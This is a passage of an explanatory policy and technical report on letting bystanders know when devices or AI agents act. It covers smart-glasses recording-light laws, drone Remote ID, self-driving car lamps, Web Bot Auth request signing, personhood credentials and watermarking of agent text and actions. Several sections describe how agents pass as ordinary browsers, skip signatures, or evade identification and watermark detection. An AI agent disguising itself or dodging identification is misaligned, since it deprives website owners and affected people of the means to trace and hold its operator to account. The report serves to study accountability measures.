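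In the version of 25 June 2026, the indicator could be a light, a sound or something else, as long as a reasonable person nearby would be aware of the recording. This standard depends on the effect on bystanders and not on the size or brightness of a lamp. The bill also prohibited:

- making or selling technology designed, marketed or likely to be used mainly for disabling an indicator;
- buying or otherwise acquiring such technology;
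- using any technology to disable an indicator, even temporarily.

Each violation carried a civil penalty of $2,500. Disabling an indicator was also a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $1,500. The committee expected that injured people could sue under California's existing privacy statute for $5,000 per violation or three times their losses, whichever was greater.

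Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Its indicator requirement would have started in 2028 (ABC News, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*, 2026). Newsom agreed that invasive uses of the glasses "demand a legislative response" but thought the bill could also cover smartwatches and duplicate existing law (Sataua, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*, 2026).

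The objection about scope has some merit. The June definition covered any device worn on the body that can record sound or video "or transmit data received by the device" to another device or the internet. Read literally, that includes a chest strap that sends a runner's heart rate to a phone. A narrower definition would have fixed this without changing the rest of the bill.

The argument about duplication is weaker, because California's existing laws don't require a device to show that it is recording. They punish people who secretly record confidential conversations or who film others in places where they reasonably expect privacy.

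The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 965* (2026), which took effect on 1 August, prohibits anyone taking part in a face-to-face conversation from intentionally using recording glasses to film or transcribe it unless all participants are "specifically notified". The law doesn't mention lights, and a small light probably wouldn't meet that standard on its own, so the wearer would have to tell people.

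The exceptions remove most bystanders from the law's protection. The law doesn't cover recording by someone outside the conversation, or background capture in public places that isn't directed at anyone. Participants may also record without notice in their own home, vehicle or workplace. A shop assistant could therefore apparently use smart glasses to record a customer's words without saying so, while the customer would have to notify the assistant.

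Enforcement depends on private lawsuits. The claimant must prove actual damages from unlawful recording "and dissemination", so a person whose secretly recorded conversation never left the wearer's phone may have no claim. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026) summarizes the Act with "or" instead of "and", which would make a claim much easier, but the Act is the binding text.

Pennsylvania's HB 2603 is closer to the Californian approach. It would require all smart glasses made, sold or used in the state to have a visible indicator for both video and audio recording, according to Pennsylvania House's *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*. Manufacturers and retailers would have to include the light, according to BGR's *New Law Would Require A Recording Light On All Smart Glasses Sold*. Retailers would also have to give buyers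 a separate written notice of the requirements, and individuals could not "disable or obstruct" the indicator, as Moneywise quotes the bill. By October, according to Sataua, the bill also prohibited devices from using biometric data to identify people other than the user. A recording light alone can't show bystanders whether a device is identifying them.

A House committee advanced the bill in October 2026, and WPXI reported on 23 November that it still needed the Senate's approval and a signature (*Thinking of buying smart glasses for the holidays?*, 2026). The state's two-year legislative session ended a week later, and bills that don't pass by then have to start again. Even bills with support from both parties were unlikely to pass. Gonzalez reported that the legislature expected to pass its fewest individual bills since at least 1973 (*As Pennsylvania’s Legislature Wraps Up Its Session,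 Many Bipartisan Bills Are Poised*, 2026).

### Remote ID for drones

In the United States, Part 89 of the federal aviation regulations requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio throughout the flight. This requirement, called Remote ID, has applied to pilots since September 2023, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delayed enforcement until March 2024.

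A drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts its serial number or a temporary session identifier; its position, altitude and speed; the control station's position and altitude; the time; and whether there is an emergency. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the control station's current position. Flights within certain FAA-recognised areas, such as model flying fields, are exempt, as are recreational drones of up to 250 grams, many of which carry good cameras.

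The rule requires drones to broadcast in a radio format that ordinary personal devices can receive, which in practice means Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A neighbour who is close enough can pick up the broadcast with a compatible phone and a suitable app. The neighbour sees a number but no name. The FAA can link the number to a registered owner and shares that information with law enforcement. This is close to the licence-plate model that Chan and colleagues propose for AI agents. One large difference is that the drone's broadcast also shows strangers where the operator is standing.

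A drone pilot and a drone retailer argued in court that locating pilots in this way amounted to a warrantless search. A federal appeals court rejected their challenge to the rule in 2022, reasoning that people who fly drones in the open generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of their equipment.

The broadcast is more useful to the person below for establishing who is responsible for the drone than for learning its purpose. Police can use it to trace the owner, but it doesn't show whether the camera is recording, or whether a person or an AI system is flying the drone. The person also needs the app to learn anything from the broadcast.

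Remote ID rules expressly require manufacturers to design and produce the drone in a way that "reduces the ability of a person to tamper" with the function. A drone can meet this standard even if a determined owner may still succeed in tampering with it. The drone must also test its Remote ID before each flight and must not be able to take off if the equipment isn't working. If the equipment fails in flight, the drone only has to warn the pilot, who must then land as soon as practicable. This is sensible because a drone that stopped working in mid-flight could fall on somebody. An add-on module must also resist tampering and test itself, but it does not have to prevent the drone from taking off.

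Someone can fake a broadcast even if the drone itself resists tampering, because the rule does not require a digital signature on the message. A neighbour's phone therefore can't verify that the serial number belongs to the drone overhead.

A June 2024 review of Remote ID by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found that state, local and tribal police knew little about the system or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was still developing an interface to give police registration data, so an officer might well have been unable to match a broadcast number to a name while the drone was still in the air. A presidential order of June 2025 directed the government to give law enforcement automated, real-time access to this information.

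Late in 2024, residents of New Jersey and neighbouring states reported a wave of mysterious drones. Federal agencies received more than 5,000 tips, of which about 100 produced leads worth pursuing. The agencies concluded that people had seen lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. Remote ID could have settled some of these sightings, but a phone that received no signal would have settled very few, because the object could still have been an illegal drone, an exempt one, a drone out of range or an aeroplane.

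### Turquoise lamps on self-driving cars

Walsh's 2015 proposal included a magenta light for self-driving cars, but the industry chose turquoise. SAE International, an engineering standards body, describes the lamp in J3134, a recommended practice first published in 2019. The lamp shines while the automated driving system is in control. Turquoise stands out because other vehicle lights don't use it, and drivers are unlikely to confuse it with a red brake light or an amber indicator.

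The lamp is most useful on a car that still has someone in the driver's seat. Without it, a pedestrian or police officer who sees that person reading can't tell whether the car is driving itself or the driver is being careless. A taxi with an empty front seat and a roof full of sensors is easier to recognize as self-driving.

J3134 is voluntary, and a manufacturer that wants to follow it may first need permission, because state laws often restrict the colours a car may show. The federal lighting standard does not require a lamp that signals automated driving. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that two states had approved turquoise lamps on cars with its Drive Pilot system, which takes over in some motorway traffic. California's approval covered test vehicles for two years, and Nevada's covered production cars from model year 2026. Neither approval required other manufacturers to fit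 the lamps, so a car in Nevada with no turquoise lamp lit may still be driving itself.

By 2024, several manufacturers in China had sold the public cars with turquoise lamps. Some of those lamps came on while the car was only assisting a driver, who still had to watch the road. This weakens the signal even without tampering, because a pedestrian can't tell from the colour whether the driver may look away, which is the main thing the lamp in J3134 is supposed to convey.

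Turquoise lamps are more likely to be faked than removed. A driver who wants to use a phone has a motive to fit one, since it would suggest to the police that the car is driving itself. J3134 describes what a genuine lamp should look like but doesn't prevent copying. Preventing fakes depends on general vehicle lighting laws and on officers who can check whether the model has an automated system.

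### Duties on makers, users and sellers of modifications

| Rule | Maker or retailer | User | Seller of modifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 25-2 | No duty to build in a signal | Business must make filming easy to recognise | No specific duty |
| Louisiana, Act 965 | None | Wearer must notify others in the conversation | None |
| California, SB 1130 (vetoed) | Noticeable indicator from 2028 | No disabling the indicator | No selling technology meant to disable it |
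| Pennsylvania, HB 2603 (not law on 23 November 2026) | Visual indicator; written notice to buyers | No disabling or obstructing the indicator | Unclear |
| US Remote ID | Tamper-resistant broadcast; no take-off without it if built in | Must broadcast, and land if the signal fails | No specific duty |
| SAE J3134 lamp | Voluntary, subject to local lighting law | None | None |

A rule that requires manufacturers to build in a signal applies to every unit sold, and an authority can check compliance by buying one. But it only covers the product as it leaves the factory. A rule for users covers what happens afterwards, but its enforcement depends on complaints as much as that of the rules on undisclosed AI callers.

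Sellers of modifications are easier to find because they have to advertise. Ambrose opposes new rules aimed specifically at smart glasses, but suggests treating accessories that defeat the glasses' safeguards like signal jammers and licence-plate covers, which American law already restricts. The comparison with plate covers is a good one, except that the law also requires the plates themselves. A ban on accessories alone would still let Meta drop the light from its next model. Meta is currently strengthening the light, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the camera will shut off if the glasses detect tampering.

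The Pennsylvania bill may not cover everyone who sells ways to disable an indicator. Moneywise expects it to outlaw services that modify glasses. The quoted sentence prohibits an individual from using any means to disable an indicator, which plausibly covers a technician who does the work. It less clearly covers a shop that only sells an accessory for customers to fit themselves, a sale that SB 1130 addressed directly. Platforms can also act without a law. According to Sataua, Meta says it removes advertisements and marketplace listings for services that disable its light.

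### What compliance records can show

None of these rules produces a count of informed bystanders. The FAA publishes a list of drones whose manufacturers have declared that they meet the Remote ID standard, but the list doesn't show how many drones in the air are broadcasting. The GAO's findings on police are about how useful the signal is and don't include that number either. Measuring it would require detecting drones by a method that doesn't depend on Remote ID, such as radar, and comparing those flights with the ones detected through Remote ID.

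Similarly, enforcement figures don't reliably show whether bystanders were informed. A year without a lawsuit under Louisiana's law could mean that wearers always notify people, that victims never find out, or that victims can't prove damages. A Korean business that posts its drone flights on the regulator's website may have a perfect compliance record even if nobody in the street has read the notice.

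SB 1130's standard, under which a reasonable person nearby would be aware of the recording, would at least have given a court reason to consider what bystanders perceive. The Irish regulator went further in 2021 by asking for evidence from the field before anyone relied on the light. A manufacturer could gather such evidence by having people walk past the glasses in daylight, at ordinary distances and without warning, then asking them whether the camera was on.

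## How AI agents can sign their web traffic

EU law requires no signal from AI agents that only browse or shop, so a website can learn about such a visit only from the request itself. In most requests, the only clues about the sender are a network address and a name that the sender's own software supplies.

### Why names and addresses are weak evidence

Every browser sends a line of text called the User-Agent, which names the program and its version, but any program can put any name there. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that even an honest agent may send a misleading User-Agent. Many agents control an ordinary copy of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, and need websites to treat them as that browser so that pages display properly. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison inspected a request from OpenAI's ChatGPT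 agent and found that its User-Agent named the program as Chrome. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is partly about whether a shopping agent may pass for an ordinary browser.

A network address (IP address) is harder to fake, because the website's reply has to reach it, but it often identifies the wrong party. Many operators rent computers from a cloud company, which publishes the addresses as its own. The operator can also publish them as its agent's, but little connects that list to whoever is renting the machines. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, and the block may come with a bad reputation from its previous owner. An agent on a home computer shares an address with the rest of the household.

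An operator could also agree on a password with each website its agent visits, but this is impractical for more than a few sites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) concludes that until agents can prove what they are, their declarations are voluntary for vendors and a liability for everyone else.

### The origins of Web Bot Auth

In February 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures*. It describes a general method for signing parts of a web request, but each application must specify which parts to sign and where to publish the keys. Web Bot Auth specifies both for automated traffic.

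In April 2025, Thibault Meunier proposed that AI agents sign their web traffic using HTTP Message Signatures. He works at Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for many websites. Another participant on the mailing list asked why he hadn't used an existing extension of OAuth, a common system for granting access to online accounts. Meunier (2025) replied that the extension would work too, but that HTTP Message Signatures suited a first attempt better while nobody was sure which parts of a request needed signing.

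The IETF chartered a working group in October 2025, and Meunier and Major's proposal has been a working-group draft since 1 September 2026. The draft expires in March 2027 unless the group renews or replaces it, and its details may still change.

### Signing a request

The operator generates a key pair, keeps the private key where its agent can use it, and publishes the public key in a directory. The directory is a small file, normally kept at a fixed location on the operator's domain. Websites fetch it over an encrypted connection, which assures them that it came from that domain. No central authority has to approve the key.

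Operators should replace their keys from time to time. They add the new key to the directory before they start using it and remove the old one when it expires. Websites identify an agent by its directory's address rather than its key, so the agent keeps its reputation when the key changes.

With each request, the agent sends three extra lines of information, called headers. Signature-Agent tells the website where the directory is, Signature-Input lists what the agent signed and under what conditions, and Signature contains the result. In the draft's own example, an invented agent asks an invented website for a single page:

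| Element | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signed parts | The website's host name and the Signature-Agent entry | Tie the signature to one website and one directory |
| created | 1700000000 | Time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 (14 November 2023) |
| expires | 1700011111 | End of validity, 11,111 seconds or about three hours later |
| keyid | A shortened placeholder | Selects the right key from the directory |
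| tag | web-bot-auth | States what the signature is for |
| Signature-Agent | The address of an invented signer | Shows where to find the public key |

The agent copies the signed parts and the conditions into a short text with a fixed format, called the signature base. It signs this text, the message *m*, with its private key to produce *s*. Since *m* includes the two times, changing them to make the signature last longer would invalidate it. The key identifier is a hash of the public key, a short fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the key.

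The website, or a company that filters traffic on its behalf, then carries out the check:

1. It reads the three headers and looks at the tag.
2. It fetches the directory named in Signature-Agent, unless it already has a recent copy.
3. It finds the key that matches the key identifier.
4. It confirms that the signature has not expired.
5. It rebuilds *m* from the request it received and uses the public key to check *s* against it.

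Meunier and Major distinguish three outcomes when a website checks a signed request. The request is verified if everything matches, invalid if the signature or its dates fail the check, and unverified if the website can't decide, for instance because the directory is offline. They advise websites to treat unverified status as one clue among others, since the fault may lie with the directory rather than the agent. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says the firewall it sells to websites reports four results: verified, invalid, expired and unknown bot.

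### What the signature covers

The example signs only the minimum that the draft requires, so anyone with a copy of the request could reuse its signature at the same website, even for a different page, for about three hours. Agents can reduce this risk by also signing the page's path and the type of request, and by giving the signature a short lifetime. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. In the ChatGPT request that Willison inspected, the signature covered the path and the request type and was valid for one hour.

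None of these parts includes the body of a request, which carries content such as a comment or an order form. To protect the body, an agent must add a hash of it to the request and sign that too, which is optional under the draft. Most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body. But the body matters most to a volunteer maintainer, because it contains the message the agent posts.

Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, told an IETF mailing list in October that he and a colleague were concerned that the mechanism might not be strong enough. He proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would be useless on another connection. The September draft does not require this.

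### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at the stated address signed the listed parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. The draft includes no safeguard against this because it is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

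The signature also doesn't show which person gave the agent its instructions. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the operator and notes that end users can control the agent. All of those users send requests under OpenAI's keys, so only OpenAI can find out who was using the agent. The draft advises against giving individuals their own keys, since websites could use them to track people.

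A signed request still helps with the tracing problem that Chocron and colleagues describe. It shows the victim of a harmful agent which company to contact, and it gives that company an exact time to look for in its logs.

A signature doesn't prove that an AI model was involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, just as a program can log in with a person's password. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign as the agent. The operator can only respond by removing the key from its directory, and websites continue to accept the key until they refresh their copies of the directory. The draft's sample directory lets them keep a copy for a day.

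Meunier and Major state that a missing signature doesn't show that a request's sender is human, automated or trying to avoid detection.

### Why an operator would bother to sign

Web Bot Auth resists forgery, because signing as OpenAI requires OpenAI's private key, but it doesn't prevent an agent from leaving out its signature. *FP-Agent* (2026), which studies how to recognise browsing agents by other traces, calls voluntary systems of this kind ineffective against agents that don't identify themselves. Signing can spread only if websites treat unsigned agents worse, which the draft leaves up to them.

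Some tools for treating verified AI agents differently from unverified ones already exist. AWS's firewall has automatically allowed verified agents since November 2025 (AWS, 2025), and since June 2026 publishers have been able to charge verified AI search crawlers one price and unverified agents another (AWS, 2026). AWS also offers a browser for agents that signs their requests so that they meet fewer of the puzzles websites use to stop bots, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025).

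Websites can put only limited pressure on agents to sign, because people's browsers don't sign either. A shop that blocked every unsigned request would lose almost all its customers. It can penalise only the unsigned visitors it suspects of being automated based on other evidence, such as unusually fast clicking. An agent that passes for a person escapes the penalty, whereas signing would subject it to any rules and prices the shop applies to bots. Agents that are hard to detect therefore have the least incentive to sign.

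### Who signs and who checks

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of 30 agents to sign its requests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the company now signs requests from ChatGPT's cloud browser, and four firms that filter or host web traffic (Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel) check the signatures automatically.

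Google introduced the name Google-Agent for its user-directed agents in March 2026 and published instructions for checking their signatures in May, according to its *Changelog* (2026). *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google signs only some of these agents' requests and that websites should keep checking addresses and User-Agent names as well. A website that followed OpenAI's example and expected every genuine request to carry a signature would wrongly reject some of Google's.

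Smaller operators can sign their agents' traffic too. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, and Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI applications, as early partners in its programme for signed agents. On the receiving side, the ticket seller SeatGeek built its own check for ChatGPT's signatures and compared its results with those from Cloudflare's software to find mistakes.

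Payment networks have added a registration system to request signing. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay require an agent to register with the network, which publishes the agent's key in its own directory. The signature includes a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a number that the agent may use only once, so a shop can reject a copied request. American Express plans to use Web Bot Auth as well. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants to verify the signatures of agents that Visa has approved.

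A signature means more when the agent is registered. According to Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, the networks check that an agent confirms the consumer's identity, gets permission to buy, protects card details, records what the consumer asked for and follows privacy rules. These checks mainly protect the consumer and the shop, and don't cover how the agent treats anyone else.

The payment schemes also differ from the IETF draft. The draft requires the tag "web-bot-auth" and lets websites discard signatures with any other tag, while the guide lists separate tags for Visa and Mastercard agents. Mastercard wants shops to reject payment-scheme signatures that are valid for more than eight minutes, although the sample request in its own guide is valid for an hour. A shop that wants to recognise all the major agents has to support several variants of the signing method.

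Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard made open source in March 2026. It links a consumer's verified identity, the instructions given to the agent and the resulting transaction in a tamper-resistant record. This adds the information about instructions that Web Bot Auth leaves out, but only for purchases. The record is intended for shops, card issuers and whoever settles a dispute, and each party sees only what it needs.

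### How the information could reach people

Signed requests are read by the website's own software or, often, by that of a company such as Cloudflare, which decides which traffic reaches the site. The shopkeeper or the maintainer does not see the signature or the filtering.

Suppose an agent posts a comment on the maintainer's project. For the maintainer to learn about the agent, its operator must sign the request that contains the comment, ideally with a hash of the text. The filtering company must verify the signature and pass the result to the platform that hosts the project. The platform must store the result with the comment and display something like "posted by an AI agent, signed by OpenAI" beside it. The draft provides for passing on the result but doesn't require anyone to store or display it.

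IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a related draft, describes a file in which a signer can state its identity, its purpose and how many requests it expects to send. A platform could use the file to show people the signer's name and purpose instead of a technical address. But the signer writes the file, so the stated purpose is only as reliable as the signer.

The platform has mixed motives for showing such a label, which might reassure users who worry about bots but could also reveal how much of the platform's activity is automated. The label could also mislead readers if only honest operators sign, because people may then assume that every unlabelled comment comes from a human. Meunier and Major warn websites against drawing that conclusion.

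Signing can help only when an agent reaches a person through a website. The shopkeeper receives no web headers with a phone call, and neither does someone who passes a pair of smart glasses in the street.

### The gatekeeping objection

EFF supports protecting websites from bots that overload them but opposes cryptographic identification of bots. With signatures, it argues, websites could easily block competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid, and could restrict access to an approved list. Researchers, archivists, small companies and disabled people who rely on automated accessibility tools would suffer most. Automated access also lets journalists investigate companies that don't want to be investigated, and a signature would identify the journalists to those companies.

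Some critics also worry that a few intermediaries would write the approved lists. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) accepts that signing each request is the right long-term foundation but objects that Cloudflare's version makes the company "the arbiter and on-ramp". Tech Policy Press had raised a similar concern that Cloudflare's blocking of AI crawlers would leave access only to large firms that can pay.

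Supporters can answer that the draft itself creates no gatekeeper, because anyone with a domain can publish a key and a website can check it without asking Cloudflare. Cloudflare has also proposed an open format for lists of signers that any website could use. Mastercard advises shops not to block agents that consumers run themselves just because they lack the networks' credentials.

These answers show that websites can avoid gatekeeping, but not that they will. Most small websites will accept their filtering company's default settings rather than assess signers one by one, and AWS's default already favours verified agents. Websites could block bots before signatures existed, but their lists of approved bots were unreliable because anyone could copy an approved name. Reliable identification makes an approved list much more practical, and therefore attractive to a site under heavy load.

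### Signing without a name

Web Bot Auth does not suit operators who want to remain anonymous. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and suggest a different protocol for such cases. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes one. An operator registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether the operator meets a published policy, such as being a registered company or having paid $100. The agent can then use a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else, to convince a website that it has the anchor's approval. The website learns which anchor approved the agent, but not which agent it is.

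The website can still limit how many requests each agent makes, but it can't block one particular agent, connect its visits or audit its behaviour. Rescorla and Barnes accept this limitation because it makes discrimination against individual bots harder. It is a considerable drawback for bystanders, because a maintainer who has suffered harm needs to find the operator, and the system is designed to hide the operator's identity from the website.

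Anonymous credentials also shift gatekeeping to the anchors that approve operators. An operator whom no accepted anchor approves is shut out, and the system works most smoothly with few anchors. Rescorla and Barnes expect that a large filtering company could run its own anchor. The same question of who controls access has arisen over a plan to give people's browsers anonymous tokens, which Mozilla announced with Cloudflare and other browser makers in June 2026 (Jackson (2026), in *Keeping the Web Open and Private in the Bot Era*). The tokens rely on blind signatures, in which the issuer signs a token without seeing it and so can't recognise it later. One objection, published on the personal site ai.rud.is (2026), is that the open web doesn't need "another trust oligopoly". Hiding a visitor's identity from the website doesn't answer that objection, because somebody still decides who gets a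 token.

### Letting people prove that they are human

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes the reverse approach, in which people should be able to show online services that they are people and not AIs, without disclosing any personal information. The system would work without honest agents announcing themselves, and a dishonest agent would gain nothing by staying silent.

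*Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes a system with three parties: a user, an issuer and a service. The issuer checks that the user is a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it. A government could do this from its records. The user then proves to a service that they hold a valid credential without revealing who they are. They appear there under a pseudonym that other services can't link to the pseudonyms the user has with them. The proposal doesn't require biometrics, though one existing system relies on iris scans.

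Limiting each person to one credential makes the scheme useful against large numbers of fake accounts. To run 10,000 accounts that pass for different people, an operator would need credentials from 10,000 people. Some people would probably sell or lend theirs, but buying them in bulk would cost money and might attract attention.

The main drawback of personhood credentials is that they burden people who did nothing to cause the problem. Signed requests require the operators of agents to set up keys, whereas personhood credentials require every human who wants full access to enrol. People without identity papers may be unable to enrol, and others may not trust the issuer with their documents or iris scans. Someone an issuer wrongly refuses could lose access to many services at once. People could still refuse to enrol in principle, but lacking a credential would look more suspicious as more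 services asked for one. People who now browse anonymously would then have to rely on the issuer's promise and the cryptography to stay anonymous.

A credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that the person is typing. Someone can give their credential to their AI agent, and a maintainer would then see a verified human account posting messages that the agent wrote. A service could forbid this, but it would have to detect the agent by other means, and it would shut out people who need an agent to use the service, for example because of a disability. If the service let agents use their user's credential, those people could still take part, but the maintainer would need a separate signal to learn that an AI wrote the message.

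## Watermarks in what agents write and do, and the limits of making them permanent

A signature on a web request is lost when someone copies the agent's text into an email. A watermark can survive copying because it is a pattern in the words or choices themselves. But a detector can only estimate how unlikely that pattern is to arise by chance, and it will wrongly flag some people.

### Counting marked choices

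A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate for the next one a probability. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) use a secret key and the preceding text to mark a share γ of the candidates at each step. The software raises the probabilities of the marked candidates before it picks the next token. Because the marked set keeps changing, readers see no obvious preference for particular words.

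Someone who writes without the key will hit marked tokens at roughly the rate γ. The detector uses the key to work out which tokens were marked, counts g of them among T, and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of marked tokens minus the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of the marked-token count, which measures how much that count normally varies by chance. The formula assumes that each token has an independent probability γ of being marked by chance.

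With T = 100 and γ = 0.5, chance gives about 50 marked choices, with a standard deviation of 5. If the detector counts 70, z is 20/5 = 4. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, an unmarked text scores this high about 3 times in 100,000. A detector that checks a million human sessions at this threshold therefore raises about 32 false alarms. (The exact calculation for coin tosses gives 39, because the approximation is a little too optimistic this far from the average.)

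Whether 32 false alarms are tolerable depends on how many marked agents there are. If the detector finds every agent session, nearly all alarms are correct when there are 100,000 agent sessions alongside the million human ones, but 32 of the 42 alarms are false when there are only ten. A website that checks all its visitors needs a stricter threshold than a maintainer who checks one account that already looks suspicious.

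Watermarks are also hard to detect in short records. With γ = 0.5, z can't exceed √T even if every choice is marked, so reaching z = 4 takes at least 16 choices. A system that favours marked options only mildly needs many more. The choices must also have real alternatives, because a model that is almost certain of its next word or action can't switch to a marked one without making a mistake.

### From words to actions

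Text watermarks don't carry over well to what agents do. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, argue that the signal is lost twice. First, an agent uses many tokens to express one decision, such as which tool to call, so favouring certain tokens changes the wording more than the decision. Second, outsiders usually see only the action. The paper cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms in which 82.8 per cent showed the final actions but hid the reasoning.

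Behavioural watermarks therefore mark the choice between actions, such as whether an agent searches the web or reads a file first. Agent Guide, published in 2025, applies the arithmetic above almost directly. The agent lists its possible next actions with a probability for each, the software favours the marked ones, and a z-test checks whether marked actions occur more often than expected over many rounds. Agent Guide reports effective detection with few false alarms in tests on simulated social media users with different personalities.

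Largely the same group published a successor in January 2026. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, wanted to store an identifier of many bits, which can show which agent acted, and to do so without changing how often the agent picks each action. Suppose the agent gives searching the web a probability of 0.5, reading a file 0.3 and asking the user 0.2. AgentMark sorts these into three groups:

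- searching alone, with weight 0.2;
- searching or reading, with weight 0.2;
- all three actions, with weight 0.6.

The software uses the key to pick a group according to the weights, and the next bits of the identifier determine which action in the group the agent takes. The software also scrambles those bits with the key, so all actions within a group are equally likely. The agent therefore still reads a file with probability 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.3. The first group contains only one action, so it can't carry information.

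In May 2026, An and colleagues followed with SeqWM, which aims to show which agent produced a sequence of actions even when parts of the record are missing. SeqWM marks actions according to the agent's last three actions, rather than the round number as Agent Guide does. At each step it uses eight overlapping sets of marked actions, and the more sets an action belongs to, the more SeqWM favours it.

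*LoRo-Mark* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) is meant for disputes about copying, such as when a company suspects a competitor of selling the company's agent under another name. The company sends the suspect service a task with an authentication code hidden in ordinary details such as a date or a budget. The agent checks for this code and, only if it is present, chooses actions that encode an ownership message several times over.

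*Is This Your Agent?* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) introduced DASMark, an identity watermark for agents whose memory and skills change over time. It marks the short explanation that the agent writes before each tool call and leaves the actions unchanged. Training teaches the agent two slightly different styles for these explanations. One order of the two styles stands for 0 and the reverse order for 1. Because the detector compares neighbouring explanations, a gradual drift in the agent's style affects both and largely cancels out.

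### Detection and the cost to the task

The results below come from each scheme's own paper, except those for Agent Guide. Its detection result comes from An and colleagues, and its success rates come from Huang and colleagues. The household tasks take place in a simulated home that the agent controls through text.

| Scheme | Test setting | Detection | Task success without and with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
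| Agent Guide | Household tasks, software tools, simulated social network | Missed the 1 per cent significance level in all nine settings | Household 89.5% and 78.8%; tools 59.9% and 58.5% |
| AgentMark | Household tasks, software tools, two simulated social networks | 0.49 to 1.34 bits per step on household and tool tasks | Household 89.5% and 89.3%; tools 59.9% and 59.7% |
| SeqWM | Household tasks, software tools, simulated social network | Found in all nine settings, with z from 2.5 to 11.4 | Main results cover detection only |
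| LoRo-Mark | Software tools | No false activation in 10,000 ordinary tasks | Identical in three sets of 100 tasks |
| DASMark | Telecom support, retail support and sales, with four memory set-ups | 94.8% of bits correct on average | From 6.6 points lower to 17.5 points higher |

Favouring certain actions can considerably harm an agent's performance because the effects of slightly worse choices accumulate over a long task. With Agent Guide's watermarking method, agents in a household simulation needed 26.1 steps on average instead of 19.7. In the hardest type of task, which involved finding and placing two objects, the success rate fell from 78.5 to 60.6 per cent.

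AgentMark avoided this loss in its designers' tests, but not in tests by researchers with competing methods. Zou and colleagues report that it cut the share of requests an agent fulfilled from 62 to 56 per cent on data tasks, from 60 to 50 on business tasks and from 71 to 59 on social tasks. Zhong and colleagues saw success in retail support drop from 67.5 to 32.5 per cent for agents without memory. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method well, which may explain some of the difference. Another plausible explanation is that AgentMark preserves the probabilities the model states when asked, and those may differ from how it would have acted without being asked. Huang and colleagues found that asking made little difference in their own settings, but that may not hold for other models and tasks.

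An and colleagues conclude that SeqWM keeps agents useful, but success rates would be especially informative here because their software treats every action probability below 0.2 as 0.2 before favouring the marked actions. An agent may then fairly often take an action it had almost ruled out.

The range in DASMark's results mostly reflects noise in the tests. In one retail set-up, the agent's success rate rose from 57.5 to 75 per cent with the watermark, although a watermark has no obvious way of making an agent better at its job. Each retail set-up had only 40 tasks, so the rise amounts to seven more successful tasks.

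### False alarms in records of behaviour

The z-test assumes independent choices, but an agent's actions depend on one another. An agent that opens a file, for example, will probably read it next. In SeqWM, the same three actions also always lead to the same marked sets, and neighbouring windows share actions. An and colleagues point out that these dependencies make unmarked records vary more than the formula predicts, so a plain z-test would raise too many false alarms.

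Their remedy is to score the same record with 1,000 random wrong keys and rank the true key among them. Repetitions and dependencies in the record affect the wrong keys' scores too, so a high rank for the true key is evidence of the mark. With 1,000 wrong keys, however, the test can't achieve a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,001. The published test uses a threshold of 1 in 100, which permits up to 10,000 false alarms in a million unmarked records, far more than the 32 in the worked example. Screening a whole website this way would require a stricter threshold and many more wrong keys.

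AgentMark controls false alarms by reading more bits than the identifier needs and checking that they are consistent. Each extra bit halves the chance that an unmarked record passes, so fifteen extra bits reduce it to about 31 in a million, close to the worked example. The designers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of extra bits and saw no false alarms with 14 or more. This fits the theory, but 1,000 simulations are too few to measure such rare events.

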